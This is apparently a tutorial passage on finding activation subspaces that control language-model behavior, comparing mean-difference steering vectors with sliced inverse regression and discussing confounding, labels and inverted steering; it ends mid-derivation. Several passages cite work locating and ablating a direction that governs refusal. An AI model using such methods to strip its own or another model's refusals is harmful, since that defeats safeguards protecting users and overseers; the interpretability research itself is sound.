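# Estimating behavior-controlling subspaces with sufficient dimension reduction methods

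## Subspaces that control a model's behavior, and the statistics for finding them

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through several dozen layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Some behaviors, such as refusing a request or preferring a false answer to a true one, depend heavily on a few combinations of the numbers at an intermediate layer. A researcher who knows those combinations can change the behavior while the model runs, without retraining it. Language-model researchers have usually estimated them by subtracting one average from another. Sufficient dimension reduction, a branch of statistics dating from 1991, offers other estimators for this task, with stated assumptions and proofs. They estimate which few combinations of many measurements carry all the information about an outcome.

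### Activations, directions and subspaces

An *activation*, written $h$, is the list of numbers that a model holds at one layer and one token position. It has $d$ entries, where $d$ is often several thousand. Researchers usually read $h$ from the residual stream, which *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines as the token's input embedding plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to the chosen layer. (Attention blocks move information between token positions, while feed-forward blocks process each position separately.) Later layers compute from this sum, so changing $h$ at a middle layer can affect the final answer.

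Think of $h$ as a point in a space with $d$ axes. A *direction* is a vector $u$ of length one in that space, and the number $u^\top h$, the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how far $h$ lies along it. A *subspace* is everything one can reach from the origin by moving along $k$ chosen directions: a line when $k$ is 1, a plane when $k$ is 2 and the directions differ. With the directions as the columns of a matrix $B$, the projection matrix is

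$$P = B(B^\top B)^{-1}B^\top,$$

and $Ph$ is the point of the subspace nearest to $h$. Many pairs of vectors span the same plane, and all of them yield the same $P$. Data can therefore identify a subspace but not a particular set of vectors inside it, as Adragni and Cook (2009), in *Sufficient dimension reduction and prediction in regression*, point out. Xia, Zhang and Cai (2024), in *Differentially Private Sliced Inverse Regression*, accordingly score an estimate by how far its projection matrix lies from the true one.

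Two interventions recur in what follows. *Additive steering* adds a fixed vector $v$ to the activation:

$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha v.$$

The strength $\alpha$ sets the size of the push, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses it. Raw strengths do not transfer between models because activations differ greatly in scale. Within groups of similar texts, Sadeghi and Becker measured an average variance per dimension of about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. One remedy, which they use, is to make the push proportional to the activation's length, $h + a\lVert h\rVert u$. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the same kind of scaling.

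*Ablation* removes the part of the activation that lies in a subspace:

$$h \;\to\; h - Ph, \qquad\text{or, for a single direction } u,\qquad h \;\to\; h - (u^\top h)\,u.$$

Adding the same vector to every prompt's activation preserves the differences between prompts, while ablating a direction removes their differences along it. Take two prompts with activations $(3, 4)$ and $(-1, 2)$, and let $u = (1, 0)$. Adding $2u$ gives $(5, 4)$ and $(1, 2)$, which are still four units apart along $u$. Ablating $u$ gives $(0, 4)$ and $(0, 2)$. In later layers, which prompt had the larger value along $u$ can then be recovered from this activation only to the extent that the remaining coordinates are correlated with that value.

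### The mean difference

The usual way to get a steering vector needs only two sets of prompts. Suppose the behavior is telling the truth. TruthfulQA, a standard benchmark, supplies questions with lists of correct and incorrect answers, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the common construction: join each question once to a correct answer and once to an incorrect one. "Which planet is nearest the Sun? Mercury" goes into one set, "Which planet is nearest the Sun? Venus" into the other. The researcher runs every text through the model, records $h$ at the last token of a fixed layer, and attaches a *behavior label* $Y$, here 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. With $n_1$ texts in one group and $n_0$ in the other, the *mean difference* is

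$$\delta \;=\; \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,Y_i=1} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,Y_i=0} h_i .$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share. Astronomy appears equally often in both sets, so the part of the activation that encodes it mostly cancels. The subtraction leaves the systematic differences between the sets, so it isolates truth only if truth is the only such difference.

A detector built from the mean difference is also called a *mass-mean probe*. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that pushing activations along such directions switched the models' yes-or-no verdicts in almost all cases, with Qwen models the main exception. A large enough push in any direction will disturb a model, so these experiments need controls, which *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) includes. It fitted a direction for correctness on 200 questions and tested it on 617 others. Changing the push from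 the strongest negative to the strongest positive moved the measured outcome by 9.1 percentage points. The same change moved it by −0.8 points along a random direction and −0.3 along a direction at right angles to the fitted one, neither distinguishable from zero. The paper used partial least squares, which picks the direction whose score has the greatest covariance with the label. For a two-valued label and unscaled coordinates, this is again the mean difference, because the covariance of $h$ with $Y$ equals $\pi(1-\pi)\,\delta$, where $\pi$ is the share of texts with $Y = 1$.

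Success along one direction doesn't rule out that others matter. For example, a behavior may appear whenever the activation lies far from the center along some axis, on either side. The two groups then have the same average along that axis, so $\delta$ has no component along it.

### Prediction and intervention

To ask whether an estimate has missed something, one needs a definition of the whole. Statisticians use the *central subspace* $S$, the smallest subspace for which

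$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp h \;\mid\; P_S h .$$

The symbols mean that $Y$ is independent of $h$ given the projection of $h$ onto $S$. Once we know $P_S h$, the remaining thousands of dimensions don't help us predict $Y$. For a binary label, this means $\Pr(Y = 1 \mid h) = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid P_S h)$. For example, if a response is untruthful exactly when $h_1 + h_2$ plus some independent noise exceeds zero, $S$ is the line through $(1, 1, 0, \dots, 0)$. If the amount of noise also depends on $h_3$, $S$ becomes a plane.

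Tang and Allen (2026), in *RECAP*, define $S$ as the intersection of all subspaces that satisfy the independence condition, provided that the intersection satisfies it too, and call the dimension of $S$ the structural dimension. The intersection doesn't always satisfy the condition, so $S$ may not exist. *Inverse regression for ridge recovery II* (2018) gives a sufficient condition for existence, which is that the set of possible predictor values is convex, so that any point on the straight line between two possible activations is also possible. This is hard to check for a language model. Adragni and Cook assume existence throughout, and users of these methods generally have to do the same.

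Tang and Allen also distinguish a smaller object, the central mean subspace, which keeps only what affects the average of $Y$. The two subspaces are the same when $Y$ is a label of 0 or 1, because the average of $Y$ is then the probability that it equals 1, which determines the whole distribution. They can differ when $Y$ is a graded score.

Steering requires a different definition. Suppose an experimenter replaces the activation with a chosen value $a$, lets the model continue, and records the resulting behavior $Y(a)$. The *behavior-controlling subspace* $C$ is the smallest subspace such that the distribution of $Y(a)$, over the prompts of interest, depends on $a$ only through its projection $P_C\, a$. Two values of $a$ with the same projection onto $C$ produce the behavior equally often, even if they differ in other directions.

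The central subspace contains what an observer needs to predict $Y$ from the activations that prompts happen to produce. To change $Y$, an experimenter must change the part of the activations that lies in the behavior-controlling subspace.

All sufficient dimension reduction estimators target $S$, which equals $C$ only under certain conditions on the labels and prompts. For example, if every true statement in the data ends with a full stop and no false one does, a direction that encodes the full stop predicts the label perfectly and belongs in $S$, but adding it to the activation may not change how truthful the model is.

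### Covariance, eigenvectors and whitening

The estimators share a preliminary step, and two dimensions are enough to picture it. Suppose each activation has only two entries, and plot one dot per prompt. The dots form a long, thin cloud tilted at 45 degrees, centered on the mean activation $\mu$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records the shape of the cloud, with the variance of each entry on the diagonal and the covariance between entries off it:

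$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An *eigenvector* of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are the axes of the cloud. Here the long axis runs along $(1, 1)$ with eigenvalue 9, and the short axis runs along $(1, -1)$ with eigenvalue 1. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis, so the cloud has a standard deviation of 3 along the long axis and 1 along the short axis.

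Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the data vary most and discards the rest without using $Y$, so it may discard directions that predict $Y$. *Fisher Lecture* (Cook, 2007) cites the statistician David Cox's 1968 warning that the outcome could logically depend on the least important component. For example, the direction of greatest variance in a model's activations might reflect the topic of the prompt, while a behavior depends on a direction with little variance.

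*Whitening* removes the difference between long and short axes. It replaces each activation by

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \mu),$$

which in the example divides distances along the long axis by 3 and leaves the short axis alone. The cloud becomes round, with variance 1 in every direction and no correlations, and any elongation that appears in some later calculation must then come from $Y$ and not from the shape of the original cloud.

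Whitening also changes directions. Suppose the mean difference is $\delta = (1, 0)$, which lies 45 degrees from the cloud's long axis. After whitening, it lies about 72 degrees from that axis, because whitening enlarges differences along the narrow axis relative to those along the long axis. To score raw activations with a whitened direction $w$, one uses $\Sigma^{-1/2}w$. For the whitened mean difference, this is $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which points along $(5, -4)$, about 39 degrees from $\delta$.

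The direction that best separates the two groups may not be the direction along which their averages differ, even in two dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker tested the corresponding pair of directions, and a range of directions in between, in three language models. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best directions for steering were closer to $\delta$ than the best directions for detection. Their experiment compares single directions, so it does not locate either subspace, but it gives good reason not to assume that a direction that accurately predicts a behavior can also control it.

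### Regression run backwards

Ordinary regression models $Y$ given $h$. Without a formula for the relationship, the natural approach is to average $Y$ over prompts with similar activations, but a language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, and in a space that large there are no such prompts. If each axis is divided into ten intervals, the number of cells to fill with data grows from a hundred in two dimensions to ten billion in ten.

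Li (1991), *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, proposed modeling $h$ given $Y$ instead of $Y$ given $h$. Because the label $Y$ has one dimension, the task splits into $d$ separate regressions, one for each entry of $h$, each with a single input. If $Y$ is a score from 0 to 100, the method cuts its range into slices and averages the activations within each. If $Y$ is 0 or 1, there are two slices and the inverse regression consists of the two group averages, so the mean difference is the simplest form of inverse regression.

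The backward question can answer the forward one because, as Adragni and Cook explain, $Y$ depends on $h$ only through $P_S h$ exactly when, among activations with the same projection $P_S h$, those labeled 1 and those labeled 0 have the same distribution. Any shift in the distribution of $h$ as $Y$ changes therefore originates in $S$. The shift can also appear in other dimensions that are correlated with those of $S$, but whitening, together with assumptions about the distribution of $h$, confines it to $S$. Methods that use slice averages assume the *linearity condition*, under which the average of $h$, given its projection onto $S$, is a linear function of that projection. Methods that use slice variances usually add the *constant variance condition*, under which the covariance of $h$, given the projection, is the same for every value of the projection.

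### Two histories

The word "sufficient" comes from R. A. Fisher, who in 1922 called a summary of data sufficient when it keeps everything the data can reveal about an unknown quantity. Cook's lecture traces sufficient dimension reduction to Fisher's idea. Li had presented his method in talks since 1985. In his 1991 article, he named it sliced inverse regression (SIR) and showed in simulation that it could reduce ten dimensions to two with 400 observations. That is forty observations per dimension, whereas 200 questions and an activation of several thousand entries give fewer than one.

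Cook and Weisberg (1991), in a comment on *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction* published in the same issue of the journal, observed that slice averages do not detect symmetric dependence, where a behavior appears on both sides of the center. They proposed sliced average variance estimation (SAVE), which looks at how the variance changes from slice to slice. Cook developed the central subspace in its present form in work published between 1994 and 1998, giving the existing estimators a common target. Li's own term was the effective dimension reduction space, and Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021), in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding*, treat the two terms as equivalent. Bing Li and Shaoli Wang (2007), in *On Directional Regression for Dimension Reduction*, combined averages and variances in one estimator by studying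 the differences between pairs of observations. They called it directional regression and tried it on images of handwritten digits.

Steering by mean differences developed separately, and much faster. According to Sadeghi and Becker, Turner and colleagues built steering vectors from a single pair of prompts in 2023, and Zou and colleagues took a principal component of many such differences in the same year. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) and Marks and Tegmark (2024) found that the mean difference can steer better than the direction of a trained classifier. In 2024, Rimsky and colleagues based a method called contrastive activation addition on the mean difference, and Arditi and colleagues used it to find a direction that governs refusal.

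The two literatures have developed mostly separately. There seems to be no published study that compares SIR, SAVE and directional regression, under those names, for steering a language model. The case for using them rests on theorems, worked calculations and experiments with related methods, which are not equally strong evidence.

### The job in order

1. Label. Decide what $Y$ records, choose prompts, and collect activations at a fixed layer and token position. A flaw here, such as the telltale full stop, passes through every later step.
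2. Estimate $S$, starting with the mean difference and adding estimators that use variances if there is reason to suspect a symmetric dependence.
3. Check whether the activations come close enough to the linearity and constant variance conditions for the estimate to mean what the theory promises.
4. Choose the dimension. An estimator returns a ranked list of directions, and sampling noise alone will make some of the useless ones look informative, above all when prompts are few.
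5. Intervene, by adding a vector from the estimated subspace or by ablating the subspace, at a strength suited to the model's scale.
6. Test on prompts that played no part in the estimation. Compare the effect with that of random directions and measure the side effects on unrelated text. Sadeghi and Becker do the latter by fixing in advance how far the model's predictions on neutral sentences may shift, and then comparing directions at that common cost.

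## Choosing labels and prompts so that prediction matches causation

An estimate of the central subspace $S$ is a sound basis for steering only if $S$ coincides with the behavior-controlling subspace $C$. Whether they coincide depends on what the label records and which prompts the researcher collects. The researcher makes both choices before estimating $S$.

### Two routes from the prompt to the response

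A language model produces one activation per prompt token at each layer, and researchers usually take $h$ from the last token. Later layers compute the response from $h$, but their attention blocks also read earlier positions, so information in the prompt can affect the response without passing through $h$. Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock and the model refuses. Later layers may have produced the refusal by reading the activation at the word "lock". If $h$ also encodes the subject of the request, that part of $h$ will predict refusals even if no later layer uses it.

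The prompt is a common cause of $h$ and the response, which statisticians call *confounding*. Overwriting $h$ with a chosen value removes the prompt's influence on $h$, but the prompt can still affect the response through paths that bypass $h$. The intervention may therefore change the response much less than we would expect from how well $h$ predicts it.

The label can also complicate matters. In the TruthfulQA construction, someone has decided that a statement is false before the model reads it, so the label doesn't depend on the model's response.

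### When the two subspaces are equal

Epidemiologists face the same problem with mixtures of chemicals. They want the combinations of exposures that change an outcome such as birth weight, whereas ordinary sufficient dimension reduction finds the combinations that predict it. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Semi-Parametric Causal Sufficient Dimension Reduction Of High Dimensional Treatments*, gave the first method for the causal version, and Hsiao, Chang and Nabi (2026), in *Causal Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Multiple Continuous Exposures*, a simpler one. Their conditions carry over to activations:

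1. The label is the response itself. If a prompt happens to produce the activation $a$, the recorded $Y$ is the same $Y(a)$ that an experimenter would get by setting the activation to $a$.
2. Nothing confounds $h$ and the response, so $Y(a)$ is independent of the activation that the prompt would have produced.
3. The prompts produce activations throughout the region in which the researcher wants to intervene.

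For a binary label, it follows that

$$\Pr(Y(a)=1) \;=\; \Pr(Y(a)=1 \mid h=a) \;=\; \Pr(Y=1 \mid h=a).$$

The left equality holds because there is no confounding, and the right one holds because the label matches the response. $C$ is the smallest subspace that the left-hand side depends on, and $S$ is the smallest that the right-hand side depends on, so $S = C$ within the covered region.

The derivation is exact, but its conditions are strict. They come closest to being met when the response is a single token and $h$ is the last position's activation after the final layer, because $h$ alone then determines that token's probabilities. At a middle layer, where researchers more often steer, activations at other positions also affect those probabilities.

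At every layer, the prompts cover only part of the activation space. Activations from 200 prompts span at most 199 independent directions around their mean. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, that leaves at least 3,897 with no variation, so no estimator can determine the effect of steering along them from these data. A large steering strength causes a similar problem even along a direction in which the data vary, because it pushes the activation beyond any value the prompts produced.

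### Labels for prompts and labels for responses

If the label describes the prompt, overwriting $h$ can't change the label. Then $Y(a)$ is the same for every $a$, so $C$ contains only the zero vector, although $S$ may have several dimensions. A researcher who labels prompts assumes that the response depends on the same directions as the label.

Two labels that mostly agree can still yield directions with different effects on the model. In studying refusal, for example, one can label requests as harmful or harmless, or label responses as refusals or answers, and in a well-trained model these labels mostly agree. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* finds a different direction for each. Steering along the harmfulness direction can lead a model to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without reversing the model's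 judgment of harmfulness. To separate the two directions, the data need to include harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

A label taken from the response can also capture the wrong property. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied small models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct found none of 4,957 contradictions. Yuan and Vlachos subtracted the mean activation on failures from the mean on successes. Success on contradictions correlated almost perfectly with the output word "contradiction," and failure with "entailment," so the difference captured a preference between the two words.

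This vector raised accuracy to 100% when it was added only on the types of question that the model had failed. On questions that the model already handled, it lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model began to answer "contradiction" to those too. Accuracy still fell to 44.2% when Yuan and Vlachos used a principal component instead of the mean difference, so the problem probably lies in the labels rather than the estimator. They propose balancing successes and failures within each answer word so that the word's effect cancels out.

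### A topic that goes with the label

Confounding by topic is easy to calculate. Suppose an activation is the sum of a common baseline, a behavior shift $b$ if the label is 1, a topic shift $\tau$ if the prompt is about medicine, and random noise. If 90% of the positive prompts and 10% of the negative ones are about medicine, the group means are the baseline plus $b + 0.9\tau$ and the baseline plus $0.1\tau$, and

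$$\delta = b + 0.8\,\tau .$$

When $b$ and $\tau$ are at right angles and equally long, the cosine of the angle between $\delta$ and $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.8^2}} \approx 0.78,$$

which makes the angle about 39 degrees. If the topic shift is twice as long as the behavior shift, the cosine drops to 0.53. With a milder imbalance of 60% against 40%, and equal lengths again, it is 0.98. Steering along $\delta$ pushes the model toward medicine as well as toward the behavior, and in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, drawing about 90% of the examples from one topic cut a mean-based method's steering score by 46%.

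A better estimator of $S$ won't remove $\tau$, because topic predicts the label in these data. If the two groups are the same size, a coordinate along $b$ exactly halfway between them gives no information about the label, but the topic coordinate can still move the probability of a positive label from about 0.1 to about 0.9. If the noise is Gaussian and equal in all directions, $S$ is the plane spanned by $b$ and $\tau$. A perfect estimator returns that plane, and we can't tell from the labels which line in it controls the behavior. The topic would drop out of $S$ only if the coordinate along $b$ determined the label without error.

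The remedy has to come from the design or from extra records, and the simplest is to match the prompts. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs per behavior. Both versions in a pair share the same prompt and template, but one expresses the behavior and the other suppresses it, so $\tau$ cancels. However, if the wording that elicits the behavior has a characteristic tone, that tone remains in $\delta$.

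If the topics are recorded, one can instead estimate within each topic. Chiaromonte, Cook and Li developed this idea as the *partial central subspace*, which keeps the information the predictors have about the outcome once the subgroup is known. Among the medical prompts, the mean difference is $(b + \tau) - \tau = b$, as it should be. But only ten of 100 negative prompts are medical, so one side of the comparison averages only ten activations.

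Hsiao and colleagues offer an alternative that pools the topics. They subtract the topic's average activation from each activation and the topic's average label from each label. Ignoring noise, positive medical prompts then have the activation $0.1b$ and negative ones $-0.9b$. Among the other prompts, positive ones have $0.9b$ and negative ones $-0.1b$, so $\tau$ cancels throughout. The supporting theorem assumes that the topic's effect on the outcome adds to the activation's effect, which is at best an approximation when the label is 0 or 1. It also requires correct estimates of all the averages, which are easy to get for a handful of topics but hard to get for a richer description of the prompt.

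Adjusting for the whole prompt leaves no different activations to compare, because a language model computes $h$ from the prompt without any randomness, so each prompt has exactly one activation. The recorded background therefore has to be detailed enough to account for the prompt's effects on behavior that don't pass through $h$, but coarse enough that activations still vary within each category. Such a description may not exist. An experimenter who sets $h$ at random doesn't need one, because the prompt then has no influence on $h$.

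Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, apply a related idea inside the model. In their toy example, the verb "walk" appears only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The verb therefore reveals the grammatical number, and removing all information about number from an activation also requires removing the verb's identity. They instead split each activation into a concept part and a remainder, combine the concept part from one text with the remainder from another, and run the model on the result. This makes the two parts independent by construction, and the model's output shows which part it uses to choose the number.

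In GPT-2 and Llama 2, removing a one-dimensional subspace for number eliminated 78% and 76% of the information about number on this measure, respectively, while the subspace alone retained 52% and 55%. Intervening on the subspace could control the number of the generated verb, but the same approach failed for grammatical gender in French. Recombining activations gives the method independence but somewhat reduces coverage, because no real text produces the recombined activations.

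### Equal numbers in each class

Researchers often collect as many positive as negative examples, even if the behavior is rare. This doesn't change $S$. Let $\pi$ be the share of positive examples, and let $f_1$ and $f_0$ be the densities of $h$ in the two classes. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{\Pr(Y=1\mid h)}{\Pr(Y=0\mid h)} \;=\; \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \;+\; \log\frac{f_1(h)}{f_0(h)} .$$

Only the last term depends on $h$, and balancing the classes changes only $\pi$. If the model refuses 1% of ordinary prompts and the researcher raises the share to 50%, the log-odds increase by about 4.6 for every activation, and the directions that predict refusal stay the same. As *Inverse regression for ridge recovery II* notes, SIR and SAVE use the distribution of the predictors given the outcome, which balancing does not change.

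The selection must depend only on the label. If a researcher finds extra refusals by searching for questions about weapons, $f_1$ changes and the topic enters $S$. Balancing the group sizes also does not remove existing confounding. The medical example has a $\tau$ component even though its groups are equal in size.

### Binary labels and graded scores

Many behaviors come in degrees, and turning a score into a yes-or-no label by cutting it at a threshold can lose directions that predict the score. *A Two-Stage Dimension Reduction Method for Induced Responses and Its Applications* (2012) considers outcomes such as survival time, which doctors often reduce to whether a patient died within ten years. The central subspace of the reduced outcome always lies inside that of the original, but it can miss directions that predict the original outcome.

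Suppose a hostility score is zero unless $h_1$ is positive and otherwise increases with $h_2$. The label "any hostility" depends only on $h_1$, so its central subspace is a line. The label "severe hostility" and the score itself depend on both coordinates, so the central subspace for each is a plane. A researcher who wants to make hostile answers milder without eliminating them needs the $h_2$ direction, which the central subspace for "any hostility" omits.

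A binary label also has only two group means, so an estimator based on means can return at most one direction. Cook and Lee's *Dimension Reduction in Binary Response Regression* is therefore relevant here, because it examines SIR alongside SAVE and a new method based on the difference between the two groups' covariances.

Graded scores have their own confounds. If another language model assigns the scores and gives longer answers higher ones, directions that predict length enter $S$. These directions may also belong to $C$, since steering toward longer answers would raise the score, but they would then control the judge's rating rather than hostility. A graded score is better when the grades are reliable and the behavior varies by degree. A binary label loses little information when the model either refuses or doesn't.

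### Directions that predict but hardly steer

Experiments with trained classifiers confirm that directions that predict a concept well can be poor for steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted classifiers to directions where changes strongly affect later layers. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved by a median of 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. The unrestricted classifiers had evidently relied on directions that predict the concept but have little effect on the output.

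Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth classifier for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features, which are directions drawn from the thousands it has learned. Of the 100 features most aligned with the classifier, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features that were on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features only on the classifier's list. The gap narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5% when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other.

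### Inverted steering vectors

A direction that predicts a behavior can also suppress it when added. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such cases in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. They studied five concepts: truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness and willingness to accept correction. They used the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel components of an attention block, instead of the residual stream. For each predictive head, they computed the mean difference, added it at more than 40 positive and negative strengths, and discarded strengths that spoiled the output.

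For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, they picked the three strongest inverted vectors and the three strongest regular ones on one set of questions, then measured them again on another set. In one Qwen head, the mean difference vector for wealth-seeking ranked a random wealth-seeking example above a random other example 97% of the time. But each increase in the amount of this vector they added made the answers less wealth-seeking, across all the strengths they tested.

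Torop and colleagues also found a way to detect inversion without generating text. Adding a regular vector to one head moves later predictive heads toward the pattern they have when the concept is present, while an inverted vector moves them away from it. A score based on this movement classified 82% of the 90 vectors correctly. They used the score to decide which signs to flip in inference-time intervention, an established method that steers many heads at once. Results improved in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

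An attention head that counteracts a tendency already present elsewhere in the model would predict one effect and cause the opposite. Similarly, radiators run hardest on cold days, so a hot radiator predicts a cold house, even though turning it up warms the house. The study doesn't establish that such heads cause the inversion it found. Its 45 inverted vectors also don't show how common inversion is, because the researchers selected them for their strong effects. The result may not carry over to the residual stream.

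A subspace that contains a vector also contains its negative, so a vector that steers the wrong way can still lie in both $S$ and $C$. Researchers can find the right sign by testing a small intervention in each direction, which takes little compute. Even when the average effect has the right sign, steering can move some samples the wrong way. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), this happened to about half of the samples in the six least steerable of 36 datasets. Vectors built from different types of prompt performed similarly across the datasets, so rewording the prompts may not help.

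### What behavior can identify

Suppose a vector does steer in the intended direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that its success can't show that it is the direction the model uses. For small pushes, the change in the model's output scores is approximately $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive each score is to each entry of the activation. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then

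$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

and $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. Whenever such a $v_0$ exists, so do infinitely many equivalent steering vectors.

The algebra is sound, but the experiments support it less well. For five traits in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers compared steering by $v$ with steering by $v$ plus a random vector orthogonal to $v$. Classifiers rated the resulting texts almost identically, with average differences of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. Differences this small would also arise if neither vector changed the ratings much. When the researchers tested truthfulness and agreeableness on more prompts of the original kind, the difference was about 0.7, far above their equivalence threshold of 0.2. They attribute this to noisy classifiers.

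Their measurements of the raw output scores are harder to reconcile with equivalence. Adding a vector that satisfied $Jv_0 = 0$ would leave the scores unchanged, but perpendicular vectors of the same length as $v$ moved them 54% to 105% as much as steering did. Random perpendicular directions evidently affect the output, even if they have little effect on the trait the classifier measures.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number of ineffective directions from the covariance of activations over 200 prompts. This covariance measures which directions the activations vary along, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown these are the directions the model is sensitive to.

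The argument is less of a problem for estimating subspaces than for estimating vectors. The part of a steering vector outside $C$ is arbitrary, but we can still identify $C$ itself by observing behavior under enough different interventions. These observations can't single out one vector as the model's representation of honesty, but steering doesn't require one.

### A direction that predicts and controls

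A model's output language is a good test case because it is easy to measure and translations keep the meaning fixed. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, collected activations for 10,000 to 20,000 pairs of translated sentences in seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters, then computed 150 principal components at each layer and kept the one that best separated the two languages. The label describes the input sentence, so good separation does not by itself show that the component controls the output language.

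At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English toward Chinese made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random push of the same size. Steering from Chinese toward English reduced the Chinese share to 0.1%, while the random push left it at 86.6%. At least for this model and layer, a direction found by prediction also controls the response's language.

The same procedure worked much less well at other layers. In Qwen 3.5-2B, early layers were hard to steer toward Chinese, and steering was reliable only at layers 17 to 23. Ablating the axis while the model was writing Chinese had little effect in early and middle layers but caused a large shift toward English at the last layer, so the model doesn't depend on this one direction at every layer. The results also depended on steering strength. On 200 science questions, moderate steering produced Chinese reasoning in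 98% of answers, with 80.5% accuracy. Strong steering produced Chinese every time, but none of the answers were valid.

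## Mean differences and sliced inverse regression

Even if the labels and prompts are good enough for the central subspace $S$ to coincide with the behavior-controlling subspace, the researcher still has to estimate $S$, and the mean difference $\delta$ generally lies outside it. If a behavior depends on one entry of an activation, the average of every entry correlated with that one also shifts with the behavior, and $\delta$ includes all of these shifts. Sliced inverse regression (SIR) uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to remove the shifts that arise only from correlation.

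### From the linearity condition to the slice means

Let $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_k$ be vectors that span $S$, and let them be the columns of a matrix $B$. All the information that $h$ has about the behavior is then in the $k$ numbers $B^\top h$. Li stated the linearity condition as a requirement on every linear combination of the activation's entries. For each vector $b$ there must be constants $c_0,\dots,c_k$ such that

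$$E[b^\top h \mid B^\top h] \;=\; c_0 + c_1\,\beta_1^\top h + \dots + c_k\,\beta_k^\top h .$$

If $S$ is a line, this means that the average of any other activation entry, taken over prompts with the same value along the line, must change linearly with that value. Gaussian activations satisfy the condition, as do activations from any distribution with elliptical contours. *A convex formulation for high-dimensional sparse sliced inverse regression* (2018) notes that the condition involves only the distribution of the predictors, which here are the activations. The behavior may therefore depend on $B^\top h$ through a threshold, a curve or any other function.

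The derivation has three steps. First, subtract the mean $\mu$, so that the constants $c_0$ disappear. The condition then says that for some matrix $A$,

$$E[h-\mu \mid B^\top h] \;=\; A\,B^\top (h-\mu).$$

To find $A$, multiply both sides on the right by $(h-\mu)^\top B$ and average over all prompts. The left side becomes $\Sigma B$ and the right side becomes $A\,B^\top\Sigma B$, so

$$A \;=\; \Sigma B\,(B^\top \Sigma B)^{-1}.$$

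Second, bring in the label. By the definition of $S$, someone who already knows $B^\top h$ learns nothing more about $h$ from $Y$, so the average of $h-\mu$ given both $B^\top h$ and $Y$ is the same as the average given $B^\top h$ alone. Third, average over the prompts with label $y$, whose mean activation is $\mu_y$:

$$\mu_y - \mu \;=\; \Sigma B\,(B^\top \Sigma B)^{-1} B^\top(\mu_y-\mu).$$

The right side is $\Sigma$ times a linear combination of the columns of $B$, so each slice mean minus $\mu$ lies in $\Sigma S$, the subspace we get by multiplying every vector in $S$ by $\Sigma$. *Slicing-free Inverse Regression in High-dimensional Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2023) calls the span of these centered means the inverse regression subspace.

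For a binary label with a share $\pi$ of positive examples, $\mu_1-\mu = (1-\pi)\,\delta$. It follows that

$$\delta \in \Sigma S \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Sigma^{-1}\delta \in S .$$

Nothing in the argument puts $\delta$ itself in $S$.

Cook and Weisberg gave a slightly different proof for whitened activations. They split each slice mean into a part inside the whitened central subspace and a remainder orthogonal to it. The remainder is zero when linearity holds and otherwise equals the error in the slice mean.

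### Two correlated entries

A small example shows how large the difference can be. Let $h = (h_1, h_2)$ be Gaussian, where both entries have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Suppose the model shows the behavior exactly when $h_1$ is positive, so $S$ is the line spanned by $(1,0)$.

The average of $h_1$ is about 0.80 in the positive group and −0.80 in the other. For a given $h_1$, the average of $h_2$ is $0.8\,h_1$, which makes the group averages of $h_2$ about 0.64 and −0.64. Hence

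$$\delta \approx (1.60,\ 1.28) \;\propto\; (1,\ 0.8),$$

which is 38.7 degrees from the true direction. Multiplying by the inverse covariance gives

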